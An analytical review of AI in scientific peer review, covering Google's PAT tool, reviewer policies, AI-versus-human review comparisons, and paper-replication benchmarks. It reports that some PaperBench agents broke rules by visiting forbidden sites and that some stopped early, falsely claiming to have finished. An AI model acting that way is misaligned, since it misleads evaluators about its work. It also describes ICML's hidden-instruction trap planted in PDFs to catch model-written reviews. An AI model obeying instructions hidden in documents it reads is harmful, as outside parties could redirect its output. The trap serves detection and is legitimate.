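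The helpfulness figures vary between accounts. For ICML, the later paper gives 733 responses, with 90.7% of respondents finding the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the earlier account gives 869 responses and 73.3%. For STOC, the share who found it helpful is 92.7%, 94% or 97%, depending on the account. All the accounts are favourable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. Both ICML accounts give the same figures for theoretical gaps and new experiments.

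Those two figures are also more informative because they depend on what authors did. An author close to a deadline has little reason to spend an hour repairing a sound proof. One STOC author wrote that PAT had found a bug the team had missed for months, and that fixing it required seven or eight pages of new technical material.

The respondents may still have been unrepresentative. At ICML, there was about one response for every five papers that used PAT, and authors whom PAT had helped may have been more likely to respond than those who had received useless comments. Assuming that each response concerned a different paper and that authors with theoretical results responded as often as everyone else, the true rate would be about 7% if none of the non-respondents had a significant gap and about 88% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.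 Cohen-Addad and Woodruff's figures for STOC are further limited to authors who agreed to have their feedback published.

There was also no comparison group. Some authors would have found the same gap on a last read-through or by asking an ordinary chatbot. One ICML author had already paid for two rounds of comments from a competing model and thought PAT went deeper, which is encouraging but only one opinion. A conference that can't offer PAT to everyone could assign places by lottery and compare the papers that received it with those that didn't. This would show how much the tool adds without denying anyone an available place.

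Other conferences adopted PAT without waiting for such a comparison. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues announced in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* that NeurIPS was offering the tool to authors in 2026. When ICLR followed in September, its chairs wrote that 54.4% of NeurIPS respondents had reported "an improvement in performance", but did not explain what had improved.

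ICLR gave each author one voucher and let each paper go through PAT only once, so authors could not use it again to check whether their fixes worked. Papers that arrived in the last day or two might also get less computation.

Helping authors can make reviewing easier, but Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that removes a paper's obvious faults may also make the paper look stronger than it is. Reviewers would then have to work harder to tell good papers from weak ones whose remaining faults are less obvious.

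### Undeclared AI reviews

Many reviewers use language models whether or not a conference offers one. According to Jayaram and colleagues, Pangram Labs, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. ICLR required reviewers who used a language model to disclose it and held them responsible for its output. The computer-vision conference CVPR banned all use of language models in reviewing in 2025, as Chen and colleagues note.

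ICML tried to satisfy both sides in 2026 by offering two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use one to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper. ICML applied that policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

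*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then tried to detect reviewers who broke the ban. Each PDF contained hidden instructions telling a language model to include two particular phrases in the review. Software drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both by chance. The organisers put the probability of even one false match, across all the reviews written under the ban, at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer was only mentioning the hidden instructions.

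The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML had required 398 of them to review because they were authors, and it rejected the 497 papers connected with those 398, about 2% of all submissions. It deleted the reviews, so some area chairs had to look for replacements. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had triggered the trap. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were punishing a broken promise and had not judged the quality of the reviews.

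Such a trap has very high precision and low recall. It catches a reviewer who gives the PDF to a model and pastes the answer into the form, and even then some models ignore the hidden instructions. Reviewers could also avoid it easily once they had heard of it, and it was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* gives two other estimates for reviewers under the ban, both much higher:

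| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 1.5% of reviews contained both phrases |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers said they had used a language model |
| Pangram's detector | 48% of reviews were AI-generated or mixed |

None of these is the true rate. The survey left out the people whom ICML had caught, and others may have lied or not responded. Pangram's software can mistake human writing for AI writing. (Detectors often classify a review as AI-written when a person wrote it and a model only polished it, but under the ban polishing was a violation too.)

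The trap missed much of the language-model use under the permissive policy. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under that policy said they had used a language model, but only 2.9% of reviews under it contained the two phrases. Many of these reviewers had no need to hide their use.

In the same survey, 40.7% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used one of these models to check technical correctness, which the rules neither allowed nor forbade. 14.8% had used one to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the rules forbade. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate use often blamed their workload or said they didn't know what the rules allowed. Several respondents wanted conferences to supply an approved model and record how people use it, much as NeurIPS does in its experiment.

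### What randomisation and surveys each establish

At ICML 2026, what reviewers said about AI can be compared directly with the results of a randomised trial. Of the reviewers who had used a language model, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews and 76.3% said it had saved them time.

For the trial, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random 10% of them to the conservative one. The results were nearly the same:

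| Average outcome | Language models banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chair's rating of the review, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the last two differences in average were statistically significant. The quality difference was small, and it halved, from 0.08 to 0.04, when the researchers adjusted for length. One would expect this if area chairs share the length bias that Goldberg and colleagues found, though some reviews may also be longer because they contain more.

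In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned one of the two policies to reviewers who had accepted either. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the reviewers allowed to use a model again wrote slightly longer reviews. Area chairs rated the two groups equally, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out more than a small benefit from allowing models.

The reviewers who felt that AI had improved their work may have been mistaken, or area chairs may have failed to notice the improvement. The trial also compared two policies, not reviews with and without AI. Pangram's detector classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written in the group randomly assigned to the ban and 35.4% in the group assigned to the permissive policy. The policy changed behaviour, but many reviewers in both groups used AI, so any real effect of using a model would look smaller than it is. The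 permissive policy also prohibited reviewers from asking the model to criticise the paper, the use most likely to uncover errors.

Randomisation can show that a policy or tool caused a change, but only in the outcomes that researchers measured. The ICLR and ICML trials mainly measured review length, scores, decisions and other people's opinions of the reviews. Neither trial counted how many real errors reviewers found or how many false ones they reported. A tool that doubled the number of broken proofs caught could have left all the averages almost unchanged, because most papers may not have a broken proof.

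The case of the STOC author who rewrote seven or eight pages is good evidence that PAT can find a serious bug that experts missed. A survey of volunteers can reveal such cases, but it can't establish how often they occur or whether the author would have found the bug anyway. A conference could answer both questions by assigning access to PAT at random and having experts look for errors in a sample of papers from each group, without knowing which group a paper belongs to.

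## Comparisons between AI and human reviews

The conference trials mostly measured what happened when AI joined the review process. Other researchers have compared AI and human reviews directly, by having a model review papers that people had also reviewed. They have used three methods, each with its own standard for a good review.

In a blind rating, judges read two reviews of a paper without knowing who wrote them and say which is better, so the standard is the judges' opinion. In an overlap study, researchers split the reviews into separate points and count how many of the human reviewers' points the AI also raised, so the standard is whatever the human reviewers happened to notice. In a study of score agreement, researchers measure the AI's scores against the scores people gave the paper.

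None of these methods requires knowing what is wrong with the paper, so the comparisons are much easier to run than a test with confirmed errors. However, a review can do well on all three and still miss an invalid proof.

### King and Worthington's blind comparison

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest claim for AI so far. King and Worthington work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which runs rapidPeer, a service that reviews academics' drafts before they go to a journal. They used rapidPeer's human reviews to compare AI with people working under good conditions.

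Experts in each field choose rapidPeer's reviewers, who are well paid and know that good reviews may bring them more work. The reviewers read the whole anonymised paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality, and former editors of major journals called the reviews some of the best they had seen. King and Worthington included every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, for a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews.

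Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, reviewed each paper under two conditions:

- *Matched:* the model received the anonymised paper and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers. It had no tools.
- *Tuned:* the model received a prompt written for it and could search the web, which it did 12.4 times per review on average. King and Worthington wrote this prompt before any judging and did not adjust it to the judges' scores.

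*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) used GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company, as its main judge. GPT-5.5 first read only the paper and identified which of seven areas applied, such as methods, framing, or figures and tables. It then ranked the two reviews overall and within each area, and scored each from 0 to 10. It made every comparison twice, with the order of the reviews reversed the second time, and a review won only if it was preferred both times. A judge that always favoured the first review would therefore award no wins, and one that guessed at random would give the AI a win in a quarter of pairs.

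Three former journal editors also compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that one in each pair came from an AI. The results below come from King and Worthington, Dolan, Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, and Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's overall preference | AI review in 100% of pairs |
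| The same, when GPT-5.5 could also read the paper | AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Editors' preference | AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%) |
| Average rating in the seven areas | AI higher in all seven |
| Rate of incorrect claims | AI about a third of the human rate |
| Fabricated sources in the AI reviews | None |

Turner reports that the AI reviews still did better than the human reviews among reviews of similar length, and also when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. So the result isn't explained by people's preference for longer reviews, or by language models' possible preference for text written by other language models.

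King and Worthington also had no obvious reason to want this result. King told Times Higher Education that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does.

### Whether AI reviews dominate

The result is good evidence that a strong model can write advice that readers prefer to an expert's. "Dominate" suggests more than that.

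The near-perfect win rates come from a language model, and the human evidence is limited. If the editors' 30 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for their preference would run from about 70% to 95%. But the three editors seem to have judged the same ten pairs, so their judgements were probably not independent, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects objections that other researchers raised after going through the appendix. One is that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. An editor from another field can recognise a thorough and constructive review but may not notice that its main objection is wrong. Another is that almost all the papers were quantitative, so the result may not extend to qualitative research.

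Erz also reports that a language model generated the criteria for judging the reviews, while Dolan and Times Higher Education describe them as rapidPeer's own. Both accounts could be true if the model derived the criteria from rapidPeer's instructions. Either way, the editors' overall preference agrees with the results on those criteria.

The lower rate of incorrect claims would matter more than any preference, but it has limits too. King and Worthington checked the claims against the manuscript, which exposes a reviewer who misreads a table but not one who reads it correctly and is wrong about which statistical test to use. And if an AI review made three times as many claims as a human one, an author would have to deal with just as many incorrect claims despite the lower rate.

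The model may also have had information that the human reviewers lacked. Some of the papers date from 2019, so its training data may include later work, possibly even the published version of a paper. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that recent models can identify who wrote some machine-learning papers from the title alone, so removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity. King and Worthington tested whether later work gave the model an advantage and still concluded that AI did better than the human reviewers on every measure.

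King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review than after a human one. Turner adds that the study doesn't address the other purpose of peer review, helping editors decide what to publish. RapidPeer instructs reviewers not to concentrate on that question. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave calls the paper provocative but considers its headline claims unsubstantiated. Musgrave had Claude Opus 5.5 review the paper using King and Worthington's own prompt, and the model recommended major revisions.

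For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 specialist scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They decided whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

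In a related evaluation, CMU found that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This doesn't contradict King and Worthington, because GPT-5.2 is an older model than Opus 4.8 and the top-rated reviewer of each paper is harder to match than one well-paid reviewer.

### Why comparisons disagree

King and Worthington describe two other recent comparisons, both at medical journals. Rajakumar and colleagues compared human reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles with reviews by ChatGPT, and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors at a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were AI-written. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

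Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, used all three methods of comparison on the same reviews. They collected 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. They took care to find the versions that the human reviewers had read, because a later version may already have fixed the faults that reviewers complained about. Three models reviewed each paper, and GPT-5 then rated the human and AI reviews from 1 to 7:

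| Reviewer | Rating at ICLR | Rating at *Nature Communications* | Words per review at ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 3,447 |
| Qwen3-VL | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2,579 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1,893 |
| Human | 3.5 | 4.6 | 454 |

Whether AI or human reviewers do better can depend on the choice of model alone. With the same papers and the same judge, GPT-5 easily beat the human reviewers at *Nature Communications*, but Llama lost to them. Testing only Llama would have suggested that human reviewers were much better than AI. The name "ChatGPT" has also covered models of very different ability, so the *BMJ Open* result may be a poor guide to the best model available now.

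GPT-5 judged its own reviews, so its scores should be treated with caution. It gave every one of its ICLR reviews full marks for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness, so the scores can't be used to distinguish good reviews from excellent ones. King and Worthington cite this study as a reason for checking their judge in other ways.

Prompts probably matter as well. Fichtl and colleagues had the models write each part of the review form separately for ICLR, but asked for the whole report at once for *Nature Communications*. GPT-5's reviews were more than twice as long for ICLR as for *Nature Communications*. Neither prompt allowed web search, which Opus 4.8 used in its tuned reviews. In Alharbi's tests, changing the instruction nearly doubled the share of planted errors that two weaker models found.

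The remaining disagreement between the two medical results may come from their different standards for judging reviews. The *BMJ Open* study looked at the points reviewers raised, while the cardiology editors rated the quality of whole reviews. A clear, polite and well-organised review can earn a high rating even if it contains fewer useful points, so both results could be right, even for the same model.

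### Points that no human raised

Overlap studies don't require anyone to judge which review is better, but human reviewers overlap surprisingly little with each other. In the study with 45 scientists, one AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points a human reviewer raised, and another human raised 25.8%. By this standard, the AI was about as good a second reviewer as a human.

Fichtl and colleagues found a much bigger difference at ICLR, where GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while another human reviewer covered 27%. But GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 points, compared with 11 in the human reviews, and a reviewer who raises more points will match more of another reviewer's by chance.

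To correct for this, Fichtl and colleagues cut each review to K weaknesses, where K is the average number that one human reviewer raised about that paper. They averaged the coverage over every possible selection of K. If a review has n weaknesses and m of them match a particular human point, the share of selections that include a match is

1 − C(n − m, K) / C(n, K)

For example, if only one of 36 weaknesses matches and K is 11, the point counts as 11/36 (31%) covered. After this correction, GPT-5 was roughly level with the human reviewers.

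The correction may underrate a model that puts its most serious points first, because it treats all 36 points as equally likely to be kept. An editor who read only the first 11 might find them more useful than the correction implies. GPT-5 covered serious weaknesses more often than trivial ones: 46% of those classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended changes, and 12% of the minor ones.

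*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) studied 20 papers on computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems. Wu's tool has 200 AI reviewers, which are prompts that give a model different specialities and habits. It normally picks the ten that best fit the paper, and each makes five to ten comments independently. The tool then groups similar comments and ranks the groups by how many reviewers raised them and how serious they are.

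To compare these comments with the real reviews, a model rates the similarity of every human comment to every AI comment from 0 to 1. The highest rating decides the result:

- *Same:* 0.65 or more, which means that the AI comment is essentially a paraphrase.
- *Partial:* from 0.35 up to 0.65, for a related angle on the same issue.
- *Missed:* below 0.35.

The first two count as hits. Wu found that the AI covered a significant fraction of the human comments and also raised issues the human reviewers had not. The rule for counting hits is lenient, since ten AI reviewers produce 50 to 100 comments and a comment with a related angle is enough.

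Wu calls AI comments that match no human comment "false alarms", but some may be correct, as with the unmatched reports in SPOT. Suppose the AI objects that a paper's speed measurements leave out the time needed to fetch data from memory, and no human reviewer mentions it. The objection would be a real false alarm if the model overlooked a paragraph that accounts for this time. But the measurements could also be misleading, and reviewers could easily miss this because, according to Wu, reviewers in this field handle about 15 papers per conference and spend about a day on each. The overlap score would be the same in both cases.

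The same rule would count most of what human reviewers write as false alarms. If one reviewer recovers only about 26% of another's points, about 74% of the second reviewer's points would fail when judged against the first. The rule also errs in the AI's favor, because an AI gets credit for repeating a human reviewer's mistake.

Someone who knows the subject therefore has to judge the unmatched points. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych did this for discrepancies between papers and code, most of the unmatched reports proved correct. In the study with 45 scientists, about a quarter of the AI's points had no similar human counterpart. Resubmitted papers offer an easier but incomplete check. If the AI raises a problem in an early draft and a reviewer at the next conference independently raises it too, this is some evidence that the first reviewers missed it.

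### Scores that agree, and scores that repeat

*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model's scores can agree with human scores: a close average, a close score for each paper, and a similar ordering of papers. A model that gave every paper the human average would match that average exactly but wouldn't distinguish better papers from worse ones. If a model instead added three points to every human score, it would order the papers correctly, though its average would be three points too high.

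At ICLR, Fichtl and colleagues found scores that were much too high from all three models, but only GPT-5 ordered the papers at all like the human reviewers did:

| Reviewer | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Difference | Correlation with average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | −0.01 |

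(The human scores influenced which papers the conference accepted, so some of the 1.5-point difference is built in.)

A conference could correct GPT-5's inflated scores by subtracting a constant, but Llama's scores would be unusable. Llama's written reviews were also the most effusive. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of its 50 ICLR reviews, 16 of GPT-5's 50 and 44 of 192 human reviews.

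Scores also change when the same model reviews the same paper again. In October 2026, a University of Auckland team led by Zongrui Yang published a study in which models reviewed each of 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for a little over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5 to 100% of papers. These figures come from a news report, *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), which deserves some caution because its headline misdescribes the main result.

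Voss presents this as a failure, but requiring ten identical scores is a demanding test. If a model had a 94% chance of giving a paper its usual score on each run, it would produce ten identical scores only about 54% of the time.

Human reviewers disagree far more. In Fichtl and colleagues' ICLR sample, the standard deviation is 1.9 for individual human scores and about 1.25 for papers' average scores. With 3.8 reviews per paper, this implies that reviewers' scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of roughly 1.7. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two reviewers of the same paper would differ by more than a point about two-thirds of the time. This fits with the NeurIPS experiments, in which a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

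The comparison unfairly favours the models, though, because running one model ten times is like asking one person ten times rather than asking ten people. A model can also give repeatable scores without exercising judgement. Llama gave nearly every paper an 8, so its scores would probably be repeatable even though they don't distinguish good papers from bad ones.

A conference that relied on AI scores could also find that they changed when the developer replaced the model with a new version. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* argues against treating these scores as stable measurements of quality, and recommends that anyone using them track the model version and test any cut-off score. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, as Ananya reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026).

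### Whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers

Models may also be biased towards papers that other models helped to write. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. The average scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025 looked suspicious:

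| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviewers were kinder to everyone, but kinder still to AI-assisted papers. Some research areas might simply use more AI and give higher scores, so Sharma and colleagues fitted a model that allows for the area:

score = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃PR + area effects

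P is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and R is 1 for an AI-assisted review, and both are otherwise 0. β₂ is the extra score that a human-written paper gets from an AI-assisted reviewer, and β₃ is the amount added to this extra score if the paper is also AI-assisted. The estimate of β₃ is 0.38 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.53.

This apparent favouritism turned out to be spurious once they controlled for the quality of the papers. AI-assisted reviews are more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers are weak, so these papers gain more on average. For example, suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.2 points to strong papers and 0.8 to weak ones, whoever wrote them. If 10% of human-written papers and 70% of AI-assisted papers are weak, the average bonus would be 0.26 points for the human-written papers and 0.62 for the AI-assisted ones.

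The leniency towards weak papers remains after the controls, and it matters to a conference that has to reject most submissions. Reviews that Sharma and colleagues had a model write entirely by itself were even more lenient, and their scores fell in such a narrow range that they didn't separate good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who used a model but stayed involved were much less lenient.

Area chairs who used AI to write their recommendations were more likely to recommend acceptance than other area chairs whose papers had equivalent scores. Recommendations written entirely by a model tended to be harsher, so these area chairs were probably not just copying a model's decision.

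These comparisons can't show that using AI makes reviewers lenient, because reviewers who use it may already be less confident or less willing to criticise. ICML's randomised trial gives some reason to suspect such a pre-existing difference, because its ban on language models barely changed average scores, although many reviewers ignored the ban.

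## Benchmarks that ask agents to replicate papers

Replication can expose errors that are not visible in the manuscript, but it can take an expert several days. Several benchmarks now measure how well agents can do it. Most give an agent a published paper, let it write and run code for some hours, and score how much of the paper it replicated.

### The PaperBench task

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers that ICML picked as highlights of its 2024 conference. The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify missing details and mark some parts as outside the task. It has internet access and a computer with one GPU, the kind of chip used to train neural networks. In the main experiments, the agent had up to 12 hours.

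The agent has to write all the code itself, without looking at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for visits to forbidden sites, found 10 violations in 646 runs, and scored those runs zero.

Each agent submitted its code with a single script that runs everything. Starace and colleagues copied each submission to a clean machine and ran the script there. Only output from this run counted as a result, which made it easier to spot an agent that had copied the published numbers into a file. The scripts could run for up to 12 hours but took 5.5 minutes on average, so most agents probably attempted only a small part of the experiments.

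### How a rubric becomes a score

Every paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The root states that the agent has replicated the paper's core contributions, and each branch divides this into narrower requirements. The division stops when an expert could grade a requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final requirements, or leaves, and each rubric took several weeks to write with one of the paper's authors. There are three types of leaf:

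- *Code development:* the code appears to implement part of the method correctly.
- *Execution:* a particular step ran when the script was run.
- *Result match:* the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

A leaf scores 1 if the submission meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Every node above the leaves gets the weighted average of its children's scores:

parent's score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

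Here sᵢ is the score of child i and wᵢ is its weight, which reflects its importance and not its difficulty. Suppose that an invented paper claims that a new training method beats an old one, and that one component of the method explains the gain. An agent's submission might get these grades:

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method beats the old one (weight 3) | Code implements both methods | Code development | 2 | 1 |
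| | Training ran on every dataset | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| | New method is more accurate | Result match | 2 | 0 |
| One component explains the gain (weight 1) | Code can remove the component | Code development | 1 | 1 |
| | Training ran without it | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| | Accuracy falls without it | Result match | 2 | 0 |

The first branch scores (2 + 1) / 5 = 0.60, and the second scores 1 / 4 = 0.25. The paper's score is (3 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.25) / 4, or about 51%.

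This agent gets 51% without replicating either finding. Starace and colleagues give partial credit so that the benchmark can register gradual improvement, but this means a score of 51% doesn't show that half the results were replicated. Their figures suggest that writing plausible code is the easier part. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% when graded only on the code-development leaves and 24.4% on the full test.

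### How well the judge agrees with people

Grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours, so a language model, o3-mini, grades them instead. For each leaf of the rubric, it receives the paper, the rubric and the ten submission files it ranked most relevant. Grading costs about $66 per submission.

To test this judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the judge's grades with their own. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83, against 0.49 for random grading. Its accuracy was also 0.83, so its grades differed from the human grades on about one leaf in six. Using o1 as the judge raised F1 only to 0.84 and cost $830 per paper.

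Mistakes on single leaves can cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but only if they raise the score as often as they lower it. Most leaves in a poor submission should fail, so most mistakes there would raise the score. If the judge were wrong about 17% of leaves of every kind, and all leaves had equal weight, a submission that deserved 10% would get 0.10 × 0.83 + 0.90 × 0.17, or about 24%. The real judge can't wrongly pass that many leaves in poor work, because it gave o3-mini's own submissions an average of 2.6%. But a good F1 score on leaves doesn't guarantee an accurate score for a paper. It also doesn't show how the judge would handle a submission designed to fool it, which Starace and colleagues leave to future work.

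### The scores from 2025

The best agent in the main experiment ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6.0% or less. All the models except Claude often stopped early, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1 overtook Claude, rising to 24.4% while Claude fell to 16.1%.

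Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning tried to replicate four of the same papers. On the three papers with complete data, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly while people were still reading. It barely improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

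This comparison favours the people somewhat, because their score is the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's is an average over repeated runs, and because they could use ChatGPT. But their 41.4% is still useful for judging the agents, since skilled people with two days and one GPU also scored far below 100%.

### Current models

All of these models are obsolete. Gusev and Bernal Neira looked for newer PaperBench results in September 2026 and found none (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). Wu, Tu and colleagues published the nearest substitute, a test in other sciences, in October 2026 (*PAPERBENCHX*). Most of them work at the company UniPat AI, which measured all the scores below.

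The test has 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. The agent receives a paper, a description of the experiment to rebuild and the field's specialised software. It has 4 to 72 hours, depending on the task. The graders then delete its output, rerun its code and apply a hidden rubric. They count a replication as complete if it scores above 90%.

| Model | Average rubric score | Tasks replicated completely |
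|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2.2% |

(The table shows six of the ten agents. Fable 5.1 refused 11.8% of the tasks, and its score on those comes from Opus 5.)

GPT-6 Astra's 59.1% can't be compared with the 21.0% from 2025, because the papers, rubrics and time limits all differ. The gap between the two columns is more informative. Agents earned an average of 63% of the credit for building the model of the experiment and 62% for running it, but only 43% for showing that the output supports the paper's claim. In one task, on a device that couples light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit for running the simulation but 41.9% for validating the claim, because the evidence it produced didn't establish the result.

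Difficulty also varied greatly by field. The average score was 84% in computational materials science and 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces.

GPT-5.6 Sol graded the requirements that needed scientific judgement, although it was also one of the models being tested and comes from the same company as the top-scoring model. It had less room for favouritism than a judge that only reads a report, because units and numerical tolerances were checked automatically and experts provided reference results.

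Results from earlier tests in 2026 were less encouraging. *PRBench* (2026), from March, has 30 tasks from 11 subfields of physics. The best system scored 34%, and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish. The agents understood the methods moderately well but failed to produce accurate data. *NatureBench* (2026), from June, tests whether coding agents can match the best published results in papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, they did so on a minority of tasks. Matching a paper's score is also not the same as replicating the paper, because an agent could use a different method and leave the paper's own method untested.

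Both tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that such results are weak evidence of what the next model will be unable to do, and the history of other benchmarks supports their argument. But GPT-6 Astra's 14% shows that complete replication was still rare in October 2026, at least in fields with difficult simulation software.

### Replica and Faraday

Each PaperBench rubric took weeks to write, which makes it hard to produce enough tasks to train an agent. In August 2026, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, by Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the AI company Inherent, described a way to generate tasks automatically. Their collection, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science.

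To make a task, Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a figure that shows results and removes it from the PDF, and a person then checks the task. The agent has to use the rest of the paper to run the experiment behind the figure and recreate it. It has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200 GPU. Many of the original experiments took far longer, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

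Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. The judge, an agent running on GPT-5.5, then has ten minutes to examine the submission and can rerun its code. It gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five questions and averages them:

1. How closely does the new figure resemble the original?
2. How well does the replication support the paper's claim?
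3. Does the experiment implement and test what the paper describes?
4. Did the agent use its computing budget well?
5. Did it follow its instructions and avoid cheating?

Falck and colleagues used these scores to train an agent called Faraday. It is a small model, Qwen3.6-27B, that plans the experiments and can delegate the coding to GPT-5.5, a far larger model. During training, Faraday tried each task eight times, and the choices it made in the higher-scoring attempts became more likely.

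Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and with GPT-5.5 working alone. On the 68 tasks not used in training, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's, and it beat both on 60% of tasks. It beat both on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those.

Newer papers were harder for every agent. Papers on language models were the hardest in machine learning, and those on classical machine learning and statistics were the easiest. Falck and colleagues suggest that newer papers are harder because their experiments need more computing power and are harder to scale down, and because the models' training data contains less about them. An agent may have learned the result of a famous 1990s paper in training, without seeing the figure. It could also look for the figure online, although the judge is supposed to penalise cheating.

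### What the judge rewards

Faraday's lead is a lead in the judge's opinion, so it matters whether people share that opinion. Falck and colleagues asked 20 people with or studying for a PhD to rank several attempts at the same task, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, two rankings agree on the order of a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs, and random rankings would agree on half of them on average.

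| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| A judge without task-specific rubrics and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

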